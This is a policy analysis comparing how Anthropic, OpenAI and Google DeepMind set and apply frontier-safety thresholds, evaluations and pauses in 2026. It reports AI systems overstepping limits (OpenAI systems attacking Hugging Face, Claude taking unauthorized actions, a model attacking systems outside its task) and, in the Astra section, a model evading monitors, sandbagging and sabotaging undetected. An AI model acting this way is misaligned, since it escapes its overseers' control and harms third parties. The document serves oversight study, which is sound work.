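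Anthropic revised its policy on 29 April, 26 May and 8 July 2026 without adding a cyber threshold. The policy's definition of catastrophic risk may be part of the reason. The policy is about harms such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and even a very expensive cyberattack could fall short of that. OpenAI's definition of severe harm, by contrast, includes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. If this explains the omission, the companies disagree about how severe a cyberattack must be to belong in a safety framework, but they might still agree about what Mythos Preview could do.

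### Automated AI research

All three companies have thresholds for models that speed up AI research. They worry that such models could produce even better models, and that every other danger would then arrive faster than people could prepare for it. Anthropic's threshold in principle also covers research in fields such as energy, robotics and weapons, but for now it tests models only on AI research.

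Under Anthropic's policy, there are two ways to cross the threshold. The first is for the company's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which means that Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the rate it would otherwise predict and twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that automation is a substantial cause, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

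Doubling the rate of progress in this sense means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers use three times as much computing power over a year and make their methods three times as efficient, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling that rate would produce an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year. Doubling each researcher's output would not necessarily achieve this.

Anthropic revised this threshold in April 2026 and again in July. The July revision says that a model has not crossed the threshold if AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would be without them but the overall pace stays the same or slows. This could happen if, for example, new ideas became harder to find as the tools improved. Anthropic's reason is that the forces slowing progress might continue to cancel out the acceleration. That is sensible for a threshold meant to catch runaway self-improvement,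 but a company could come to depend heavily on AI for its research without meeting the second test. Anthropic admits that it has been difficult to define the threshold in measurable terms.

OpenAI's High level avoids this problem because it concerns the help that researchers receive. A model reaches it if, compared with 2024, its effect is like giving every researcher at the company a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant. The Critical level requires full automation of AI research, shown by either a superhuman research agent or a speedup. The speedup must let OpenAI make an improvement like the one from its o1 model to its o3 model in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, and keep up that pace for several months.

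The commentary *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that this speed test comes too late. At five times the normal pace, seven months would bring almost three years' worth of progress, and OpenAI would not have to stop until much of it had happened. The commentary also objects that OpenAI does not define "several months" or explain how to compare generations of models.

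The criticism of the speed test seems right, though OpenAI's High level gives an earlier warning, and OpenAI could reach Critical sooner through the superhuman agent criterion. The gap between the two companies' speed thresholds is still very large. In Anthropic's example, the normal rate of progress is a 9-fold gain in a year. Anthropic's threshold of twice that rate would give an 81-fold gain, and OpenAI's threshold of five times would give about a 59,000-fold gain. The comparison is rough because the two companies measure progress in different units.

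Google DeepMind puts no number on acceleration. A model reaches its first level when the company has used it to speed up AI development and progress has become "substantially" faster than in the past. The wording suggests that the acceleration must already have happened, whereas Anthropic can act on acceleration it expects. Google DeepMind does, however, set earlier alert thresholds to warn that a level is near. Its second level requires a model that can fully automate the work of any of Google's teams that improve AI, at about the same cost as the people. A model that could do all the work at four times the cost would meet Anthropic's cost condition but not Google DeepMind's.

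### Loss of control and manipulation

A model could also cause harm without anyone asking it to. Anthropic's threshold for this danger depends partly on how people use the model, so the same model might cross it at a company that lets it write most of the code but not at one that keeps it away from anything important. The threshold covers AI systems that an organisation relies on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that have at least a moderate ability to pursue goals on their own and deceive people. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could commit sabotage with disastrous long-term effects. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model could interfere with the training of its successors or with the evidence about its own safety.

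Google DeepMind instead bases its threshold on the model's abilities. A model reaches the company's tracked level when it understands its situation and can get around basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out a serious loss of human control. The company then periodically assesses the remaining risk, including the risk from using the model internally. Google DeepMind classes the harm at this level as "significant" rather than "severe", so it treats the harm as less serious than Anthropic does.

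OpenAI has no specific threshold for loss of control. It studies several related abilities, including acting for long periods without direction, surviving and spreading independently, undermining safeguards, and deliberately doing badly on safety tests. But its other thresholds provide some protection. If a model is High or Critical in any category, OpenAI wants a report on the safeguards against misalignment. A model that reaches High in cybersecurity also needs strong safeguards against misalignment before the company uses it internally on a large scale, because a model that skilled at hacking might break out of the systems that contain and monitor it.

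A row-by-row comparison can therefore exaggerate the differences. If a model had advanced hacking skills, OpenAI might tighten internal controls because of its cyber threshold, and Anthropic might do something similar because of its sabotage threshold. However, Anthropic's threshold would cover only some of the same cases, because it does not cover criminals who use the model from outside the company. Those criminals are the main reason for having a cyber threshold.

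The disagreement over manipulation is more straightforward. Google DeepMind has a threshold for models that could change what people believe and do in high-stakes situations, on a scale that causes severe harm. The company calls this threshold exploratory and expects it may change substantially. OpenAI deals with persuasion outside its framework. Its *Updating our Preparedness Framework* mentions the company's rules for model behavior, its restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of influence operations.

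OpenAI tracks a danger only if it meets five criteria, one of which is that the harm is immediate or impossible to remedy. Manipulation usually works slowly, and society can respond to it. Google DeepMind accepts both points but keeps its manipulation threshold, and treats them only as reasons not to demand very costly security for a model that reaches it. The Frontier Model Forum, which both companies belong to, is closer to OpenAI here because it lists instantaneous or potentially irreversible harm among the features of risks that belong in a framework.

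### One model under three frameworks

Suppose a company built a model that could guide a biology graduate through making and spreading a known pathogen, break into a well-defended corporate network unaided, and triple the pace of AI research.

The biological ability would cross the lower threshold at Anthropic and OpenAI, and very probably at Google DeepMind, unless Google DeepMind's estimate of the expected harm was surprisingly low. The companies agree here because they have the same, or nearly the same, kind of attacker in mind, and they would all have to respond to roughly the same discovery. They might still disagree about a model whose help was less obvious. If the model could also help experts design new weapons, they would no longer agree, since Google DeepMind has no higher threshold and the other two describe different capabilities.

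On AI research, the companies agree mostly in wording. All three worry about automation and mention a faster pace of progress. But a threefold speedup would exceed Anthropic's only research threshold, provided that automation was a plausible cause and the trend pointed to further acceleration. At OpenAI, the same speedup would fall short of the fivefold test for Critical, though the model would presumably be rated High. Google DeepMind would have to decide whether the speedup made progress "substantially" faster, and would probably decide that it did. Agreement on loss of control is also limited. All three companies recognise the danger, but only two have a threshold for it, and those thresholds depend on different things.

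The hacking ability would make the model High under OpenAI's framework, might cross Google DeepMind's threshold, and would cross none of Anthropic's. OpenAI and Google DeepMind agree to some extent at this lower level, but the three companies do not all agree, and no two of them agree about a more dangerous model like Astra. There is also no agreement on manipulation.

The Forum was more optimistic in June 2025, when it saw consensus emerging that frameworks should cover three domains: weapons of mass destruction, advanced cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour. Its evidence was that every member's framework included risks from at least two of them. This is weak evidence of consensus, because a company that covers weapons and cyberattacks shares only one domain with a company that covers weapons and autonomous behaviour. Anthropic has since removed one of the three domains from its thresholds.

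SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, is hard to place in any of these groups. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers say its thresholds barely constrain the company. If they are right, where it set those thresholds matters little.

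## How companies decide that a threshold has been reached

Two companies could adopt identically worded thresholds and still disagree about whether the same model had crossed them. Each company has to choose a test, decide how much effort to put into drawing out the model's abilities, set a pass mark, pick a time for testing and have someone judge the results. The frameworks leave many of these choices open. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind SaferAI's scores, found that vague commitments make it hard to predict what a company will decide.

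### Choosing a test

The cheapest test is a question benchmark, a fixed set of problems with known answers. Some frameworks use benchmark scores as numerical triggers. Anyone with the questions and access to the model can then easily check the verdict by repeating the test. But a benchmark measures what a model knows, and the thresholds for biological weapons mostly concern what a person could do with the model's help.

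An uplift trial directly measures how much a model helps people do a task. Researchers assign people at random to work with or without the model, then compare their results. For cyberattacks, testers can put a model on a simulated computer network and measure how far it gets on its own. Where no good test exists, companies rely on experts, who question the model or weigh indirect evidence about it.

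A benchmark and a trial can support opposite conclusions. Leading models outperform experts on benchmarks of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such models help beginners in a real laboratory. In the trial, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had eight weeks to work on tasks that together model the creation of a virus. Everyone could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters.

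In the group with models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group without them. The trial's main result would have given a company good reason to think these models hadn't crossed a threshold for helping novices, even though benchmarks would have given it good reason to think they had.

However, so few people finished the trial that it could easily have missed a modest benefit from the models. The group with models did better at 21 of the 22 stages tracked, and 68.8% of its members grew cells successfully, compared with 55.3% of the others. When Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks afterwards, they estimated that a model made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

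These results don't prove uplift, but they also don't rule out that the models more than doubled a novice's chances. Whether a company would act on them depends on whether it requires proof of uplift or acts unless it can rule uplift out. Words like "significant" and "meaningful" in the companies' thresholds don't settle which approach is right.

The participants' impressions would not have settled whether the models helped, either. Over the eight weeks, participants without a model became more convinced that one would have helped them, while those with one became less convinced that it did. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The novices often struggled to get accurate answers to specific technical questions, so more experienced users or later models might do better.

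### How hard to push the model

Tests of network attacks show how much a verdict on whether a model has reached a threshold can depend on how testers elicit its capabilities. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated corporate network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the network is small and undefended, and the model starts with access to it.

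Folkerts and colleagues (2026) measured how far AI agents got on this network, and Anterola and colleagues report the results. The agents' budget is in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. With 100 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved progress by up to 59%. If Opus 4.6 gained that much, it would have completed about 10 steps with the smaller budget:

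16 ÷ 1.59 ≈ 10

Suppose two companies set the threshold at an average of 13 steps on this network and test the same model. One allows 10 million tokens, records 10 steps and concludes that the model is below the threshold, while the other allows 100 million tokens, records 16 steps and concludes that the model has crossed it.

Progress rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each tenfold increase added a similar number of steps, about six in this example:

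average steps ≈ 10 + 6 × log₁₀(budget ÷ 10 million tokens)

By this formula, the model reaches 13 steps at about 32 million tokens. A threshold of 13 steps is therefore undefined without a stated token budget. Anterola and colleagues call a threshold with no stated budget implicitly permissive, because a model that stays below it in testing might cross it when an attacker uses more tokens.

A larger token budget does not always improve a model's results. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) reports tests of five models on the same network. Three were still improving at 100 million tokens, but the other two had levelled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had apparently reached the limit of its ability, while Claude Mythos Preview was already completing a large share of the steps.

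The effect also depends on the test and on whether the model receives feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, McFadyen and colleagues raised the usual budget almost 80-fold, and the average score rose by about 12 percentage points. On a medical benchmark, a 600-fold increase added only 0.3 points. Repeated attempts on Humanity's Last Exam added about 25 points when testers told the model whether each answer was correct, and about 9 when they didn't. McFadyen and colleagues want evaluators to publish scores across a range of budgets and disclose choices such as whether the model receives feedback.

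A small token budget can still be useful for tracking trends. AISI allows only 2.5 million tokens per task in one set of cyber tests, because without the cap the newest models succeed too often for it to measure their progress. AISI acknowledges that the capped results understate what models can do, so a company could not use them to show that its model was below a threshold.

Refusals can also hide what a model can do, so outside cyber evaluators work with models that have reduced safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

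### Pass marks and timing

With the same budget of 100 million tokens, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 11 steps on The Last Ones and Opus 4.6 averaged 16, but neither ever completed the attack. Both models therefore fall short if the pass mark is a complete attack, but only Opus 4.5 does if it is 13 steps.

Chance can also affect whether a model is judged to have reached a threshold. Anterola and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 2 of 10 attempts, while AISI reports 3 of 10. A company with a threshold of 25% would clear the model based on the first result and restrict it based on the second. The difference means very little, because a model that succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts could have a true success rate from about 3% to 56%.

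The result also depends on which version of a model the testers receive. AISI tested two versions of Mythos Preview. The earlier one completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and the later one in 6 of 10. The later version was also the first model to complete AISI's other simulated network.

Outside testers have often received a model only in its final form, shortly before public release. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, thinks this is too late because some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally. Apollo's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's autonomous systems attacking Hugging Face, an AI company. That problem arose much earlier in development, so a test of the final version could not have caught it.

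Good evidence can also arrive too late to use. Hong and colleagues finished their trial in August 2025 and published it in February 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI had both released more capable models in the meantime. A company on a normal release schedule has time to run a benchmark, but probably not a trial like this one.

### Acting without a verdict

A company can sometimes make a precautionary designation, which means it applies the safeguards for a threshold without deciding whether the model has crossed it. Anthropic did this with Claude Opus 4. In 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all reported measures that Bengio and colleagues describe as precautionary, including tighter security, deployment controls and real-time monitoring.

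This approach can lead companies to act alike even if their tests differ. One company might have a worrying benchmark score and another an inconclusive trial, but if neither can rule out the danger, both add safeguards. The trial by Hong and colleagues makes the decision to add them look reasonable in hindsight, because even with 153 participants it could not exclude a substantial effect. It used leading models of that period from the same three companies.

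If a company never has to declare that a model has crossed a threshold, nobody finds out where the threshold lies. There is no record of what evidence would be enough, and other companies have nothing to compare their own judgments with.

A precaution is also easier to take when it disrupts a company's work less. A company that adds filters because it cannot rule out a danger may still want proof before it takes the far more disruptive step of stopping development. OpenAI's response to Astra fits this pattern, since the company paused only part of its work on a model that it thought might have reached the Critical level.

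### From fixed tests to written arguments

Anthropic's first policy called for tests at set intervals, with a safety margin. Fixing tests and pass marks in advance commits a company before it knows the results, and lets outsiders hold it to them. But tests become less useful as models improve. By August 2026, according to the blog commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic's best task-based tests for automated research had saturated, meaning that models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to distinguish between them.

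Anthropic now relies more on risk reports, in which it argues how serious each danger is. It publishes one every three to six months, and the August edition ran to 186 pages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The reports cover much more than test scores. In the February edition, for example, Anthropic described how it monitors internal use of Claude and protects its model weights.

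A capability test would not have revealed some of what Anthropic disclosed in an August document. The company had an unreleased model, Model 2, that was more capable than Claude Mythos 5, and it had failed to run its bioweapon filters on contractors' conversations for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* treats the filter lapse as the most serious disclosure in the document.

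Written arguments are harder to compare than benchmark scores. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Another company could use those words for a very different level of risk, and readers can't check them the way they could check a score. Anthropic also decides what much of the evidence means after seeing it, when it may be eager to release a model.

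The August report shows how much this depends on judgment. Anthropic's threshold for automated research involves a doubling of the pace of progress. In the public version, the company acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic expressed more doubt in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR, which read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's main indicators.

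In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, but concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic had treated a similar doubt about Claude Opus 4 as a reason for stricter safeguards, but on research speed it publicly concluded that its models had not yet reached the threshold.

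More measurement might not have settled the question. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Both ranges extend above and below the threshold of 2, so estimates like these leave whoever is judging to decide whether it has been reached.

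### What outside evaluators can see and publish

AISI puts rival companies' models through the same tests with the same budgets and publishes the scores by name. These tests are the closest thing to a common evaluation. AISI also gets some models, including Mythos Preview, before release. But it does not decide whether a model has crossed a company's threshold, and it cautions that its results don't show how well models would do against defended, real-world systems.

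Evaluators who review a company's documents see more of its reasoning. To review Anthropic's February risk report, METR read five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version, read a draft of an internal review, and got answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to revise the public report afterwards. These reviewers still depend heavily on what the company chooses to write down.

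Embedded evaluators work inside the company. In September 2026, after the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic committed to giving such evaluators "employee-like access". Its chief executive did this without waiting for other companies (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence called for similar steps across the industry, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised employee-like access.

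Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR had begun to receive this access and would publish its results. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six employees got workspace, company equipment and the use of internal tools. Anthropic also works with the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture, and says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess.

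A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four partners: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The evaluators have published some of the terms of their arrangements, notably in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes further details. The table compares the arrangements whose public terms are fullest.

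| Evaluator | Access | What it can publish | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Over eleven weeks: about fifteen staff interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use | Its main conclusions and the effect of any redactions, but Anthropic can redact non-public information | METR; Bot Mutiny |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people for four months: selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, with possible redactions. It can use staff discussions only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently | Apollo Research; Mowshowitz |
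| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks from early December: a handful of models, their raw reasoning and selected alignment tests | One report, with possible redactions and no results on models that OpenAI uses only internally | Transluce |

Even with the deepest access, METR could not publish a majority of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say that evidence had been redacted and describe the important redactions in general terms. Readers therefore know roughly how much is missing, but they have to trust METR about what the missing evidence shows.

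OpenAI's evaluators have less access than Altman promised. Transluce calls its access "not comparable" to an employee's, although it will give an unredacted report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of partners but thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work, because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

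By early December, OpenAI and Apollo Research were publicly disputing the terms of the assessment. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted its scope as "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation, according to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale warned that the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

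METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI but is studying different questions at each. At Anthropic it measured how much AI is speeding up research. At OpenAI it will look for misaligned behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. Under the terms published so far, no embedded evaluator will apply the same threshold at both companies, so these assessments won't show whether the two would reach the same verdict on the same model.

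## What companies do when a threshold is reached

When a company decides that a model has crossed a threshold, its framework already sets part of the response. Some provisions specify a measure, such as a filter on the model's answers. Others specify an outcome, such as an acceptable level of risk, and leave the method open. The rest leave the choice to the company's leaders.

Outsiders can check fairly easily whether a company took a named measure, though the measure may not work. An outcome is closer to what the public cares about, but under these frameworks the company itself usually judges whether it has achieved that outcome.

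| Response | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (2025–26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse | Measures: classifiers, vetted access, rewards for finding flaws | Outcome: risk "sufficiently minimized" | Outcome: an acceptable level of risk |
| Protection of model weights | Measures already in use; an outcome only as advice to the industry | General principles, which leaders apply | Outcome: a published security level for each threshold, as a recommendation |
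| Halting release or development | Leaders' choice, except in two situations that depend on competitors | Outcome: no release at High and no further development at Critical without adequate safeguards | Leaders' choice; readers have to infer that an unacceptable risk means stopping |

### Safeguards against misuse

Anthropic's provisions are the most concrete. For a model that could help amateurs make known biological or chemical weapons, Anthropic promises to keep classifiers at least as robust as its first ones, to control which trusted users are exempt from them, and to keep paying outsiders who find ways around them. For a model that could replace the rare experts needed to develop novel weapons, it promises protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses.

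Anthropic advises the industry that, at that upper threshold, even a well-funded and well-staffed team should be unlikely to get past the safeguards reliably. But it declines to commit to this standard unilaterally, so its firm promise for the more dangerous model is weaker than what it believes the danger calls for.

OpenAI may not release a model at the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk of severe harm. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approves of the kinds of misuse safeguards OpenAI lists, but finds it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Google DeepMind's standard of acceptable risk is unclear in the same way.

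Safeguards that a framework names can go out of date. Anthropic's first classifiers of this kind protected Claude Opus 4 in 2025, and a minimum standard set at their level will provide less protection as attackers improve and models become more useful to them.

### Protecting model weights

Several companies describe weight security using a scale from RAND, an American research institute, which published it in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). RAND defines each security level (SL) by the attackers that a company could probably keep out:

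- **SL1:** amateurs.
- **SL2:** professional hackers making opportunistic attempts.
- **SL3:** cybercrime groups and insiders.
- **SL4:** routine operations by the most capable cyber organisations, such as leading states' intelligence agencies.
- **SL5:** the highest-priority operations of the very best of those organisations.

RAND also recommends measures for each level, so a company that adopts a level has both an outcome to aim for and a list of things to do.

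Google DeepMind makes the most use of the scale. Its September 2025 framework paired SL2 with its thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation, SL3 with its threshold for accelerating AI research, and SL4 with the one for fully automating that research. Anthropic also associates automated research with SL4, along with novel weapons.

The two companies therefore agree on a security level for automated research, SL4, though they don't agree on one for most thresholds. But both present it as advice. Anthropic lists SL4 in the column of its policy reserved for industry-wide recommendations, and Google DeepMind introduced its levels as the minimum that the whole field should apply. At the automated-research threshold, Anthropic itself plans to complete "moonshot" research projects on security. This commits it to effort rather than to a particular level of security, so it could end up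 well short of SL4.

The similar names can also mislead. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, whereas Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard has excluded sophisticated insiders since May 2025. Anthropic reasoned that large numbers of people were more likely to get unguarded access to a model through a way to bypass its filters than through theft, and that few employees would be able to steal it. That argument is reasonable when the concern is amateurs with biological weapons, but it is much less reassuring for a model that a foreign government would want to steal.

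OpenAI's framework has security principles instead of security levels. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* argues that nobody could tell from such principles how secure the company is, and that the principles lack ways to hold it accountable.

### When a company has to stop

OpenAI's rule is the clearest of the three. When a model reaches the Critical threshold, OpenAI requires adequate safeguards during development as well as before release, "irrespective of deployment plans". The rule covers even models that the company never intends to sell, which matters because a model with Critical cyber abilities could do damage without being released. OpenAI's leaders still decide whether the safeguards are adequate.

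Anthropic's policy requires it to delay a model in only two situations, and both depend on what it knows about its competitors. Both also apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defines as those that cross its threshold for automated AI research. The policy would therefore never require Anthropic to delay a model that could design new biological weapons but did not cross that threshold.

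Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases. If its argument for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that other companies' models already pose similar risks, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the risk report. These provisions make it harder for Anthropic to make a reckless decision quietly, but the decision is still Anthropic's.

### OpenAI's Astra

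The Astra model was the first real test of OpenAI's Critical level. On 7 August 2026, the company warned that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. It paused work that did not meet its new security controls, isolated test environments, cut back the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the encryption of the model's weights.

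OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, reported that a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. The company's new monitoring starts with classifiers that inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert concerns a critical security boundary and staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

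OpenAI previously concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said one model had gone unmonitored because OpenAI underestimated what it could do. Under any framework that ties safeguards to measured ability, the safeguards arrive late if the company underestimates the model.

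On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the Critical threshold. The model had scored 100% on a benchmark that tests the ability to develop attacks from known software flaws. Because Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws. During that test, Astra also discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led trials, it found new flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and combined them into working attacks.

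OpenAI decided that its safeguards had to cover both people misusing the model and harmful actions the model takes on its own. The second danger applies during development too. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. In tests of whether a model would attack systems outside its assigned task, Sol tried to do so 56% of the time with its production safeguards switched off, and Astra never did.

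These are large improvements, but OpenAI's framework contains no figure to compare them with. A refusal rate of 91.5% means that 8.5% of the attempts got past the model's own refusals. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts with that chance of success, at least one would succeed more often than not:

1 − 0.915¹⁰ ≈ 0.59

This shows that readers can't tell from a refusal rate alone whether a risk is "sufficiently minimized". It doesn't estimate how often attackers would succeed, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI also uses separate classifiers and monitors accounts for abuse.

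OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning. The general public got a version with the new safeguards. At first, only a small group of testers could use the model for advanced cybersecurity work. A programme for defenders, called Daybreak Blue, was to follow.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed a weakness in one of those safeguards. The company's monitors rely partly on reading the model's written reasoning, and Astra was better than Sol at controlling that reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately underperform, and sometimes commit sabotage, without being detected. Most of this evidence comes from tests that asked for such behaviour, and Astra generally followed safety restrictions more reliably than Sol. Still, OpenAI was adding monitoring as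 a second line of defence while the model was becoming harder to monitor.

Whether OpenAI followed its framework depends on how much weight to give the timing. It acted before it was sure that Astra had reached Critical, which was stricter than a literal reading of the framework required. But it announced in the same document that Astra was Critical and that the model's safeguards were sufficient for release. Publicly, at least, OpenAI never had a model that it had declared Critical and could not yet make safe. Its halting rule is meant for that situation, so the Astra case doesn't show whether OpenAI would follow the rule.

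### One model, two levels of access: Mythos and Fable

Anthropic had faced much the same problem in April, when it restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations. In June it launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. The Next Web treats this as a paradox, saying Anthropic withheld its most powerful model and then "released that model anyway". That seems a little unfair, since a release with safeguards carries less risk than one without them, though how much less depends on the safeguards.

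Anthropic has since made the arrangement more permanent by giving each version its own product name. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Announcements* lists under 9 November 2026, are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

This is close to what OpenAI did with Astra. Both companies sell a powerful model to the public with its most dangerous abilities restricted, and give vetted users access to them. The approach is attractive because people who repair software need many of the same skills as people who attack it.

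OpenAI's framework required the company to reduce the cyber risk somehow, and it chose tiered access as one of its methods. Anthropic's policy lists access controls for trusted users among its biological safeguards, so Mythos access for biomedical researchers has a basis in the text. The policy has no cyber threshold, so it provides no basis for the same arrangement in cybersecurity.

Tiered access also makes much of the risk depend on how well a company vets users rather than on how well its filters work. Neither framework sets a minimum standard for who counts as a trusted user, so one company could grant access far more freely than the other even if both described their programmes in the same words.

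### Which pauses a framework required

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused or delayed work several times between the summer and the end of November 2026. Some of these pauses and delays came after OpenAI's systems attacked Hugging Face.

| Company | What it paused or delayed | Length | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release | Two weeks | Chosen after the incident |
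| OpenAI, August | Astra training, evaluation and other work below the new security standard | Until each workload met the standard | Framework, read cautiously |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned run of reinforcement learning | Longer than the two-week pause | Chosen, with Astra as one reason |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and riskier training environments | Several weeks for the training environments | Chosen after incidents of its own |
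| Anthropic, November | Training of its next model | At least six weeks | Chosen |
| Anthropic, November | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers improve | Chosen |
| Anthropic, November | Full internal use of one frontier model | Not stated | Chosen |

OpenAI's August pause on Astra work is the one its framework most plausibly required, even though it began before the company had confirmed that the model was Critical. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI attributes the two-week pause, by contrast, to the incident, and wanted the time to isolate its training systems and expand its monitoring. A capability threshold doesn't cover such incidents, because a model can cause one without gaining any new capability.

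Anthropic's summer pause was similar. The company stopped outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models after disclosing three incidents in July, and briefly stopped its own tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Most of the paused reinforcement learning had resumed by 1 September.

News reports differ on what Anthropic delayed by six weeks on 30 November. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a delay to a model's release. *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (Slashdot, 2026), which quotes TechCrunch, describes a delay to pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, and dates it from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) also calls it a training delay.

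The training version is probably right. In the passage Johnson quotes, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives no length for the release pause and says only that it will last until the misuse classifiers improve, because they were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". He describes the limits on internal use as a separate step.

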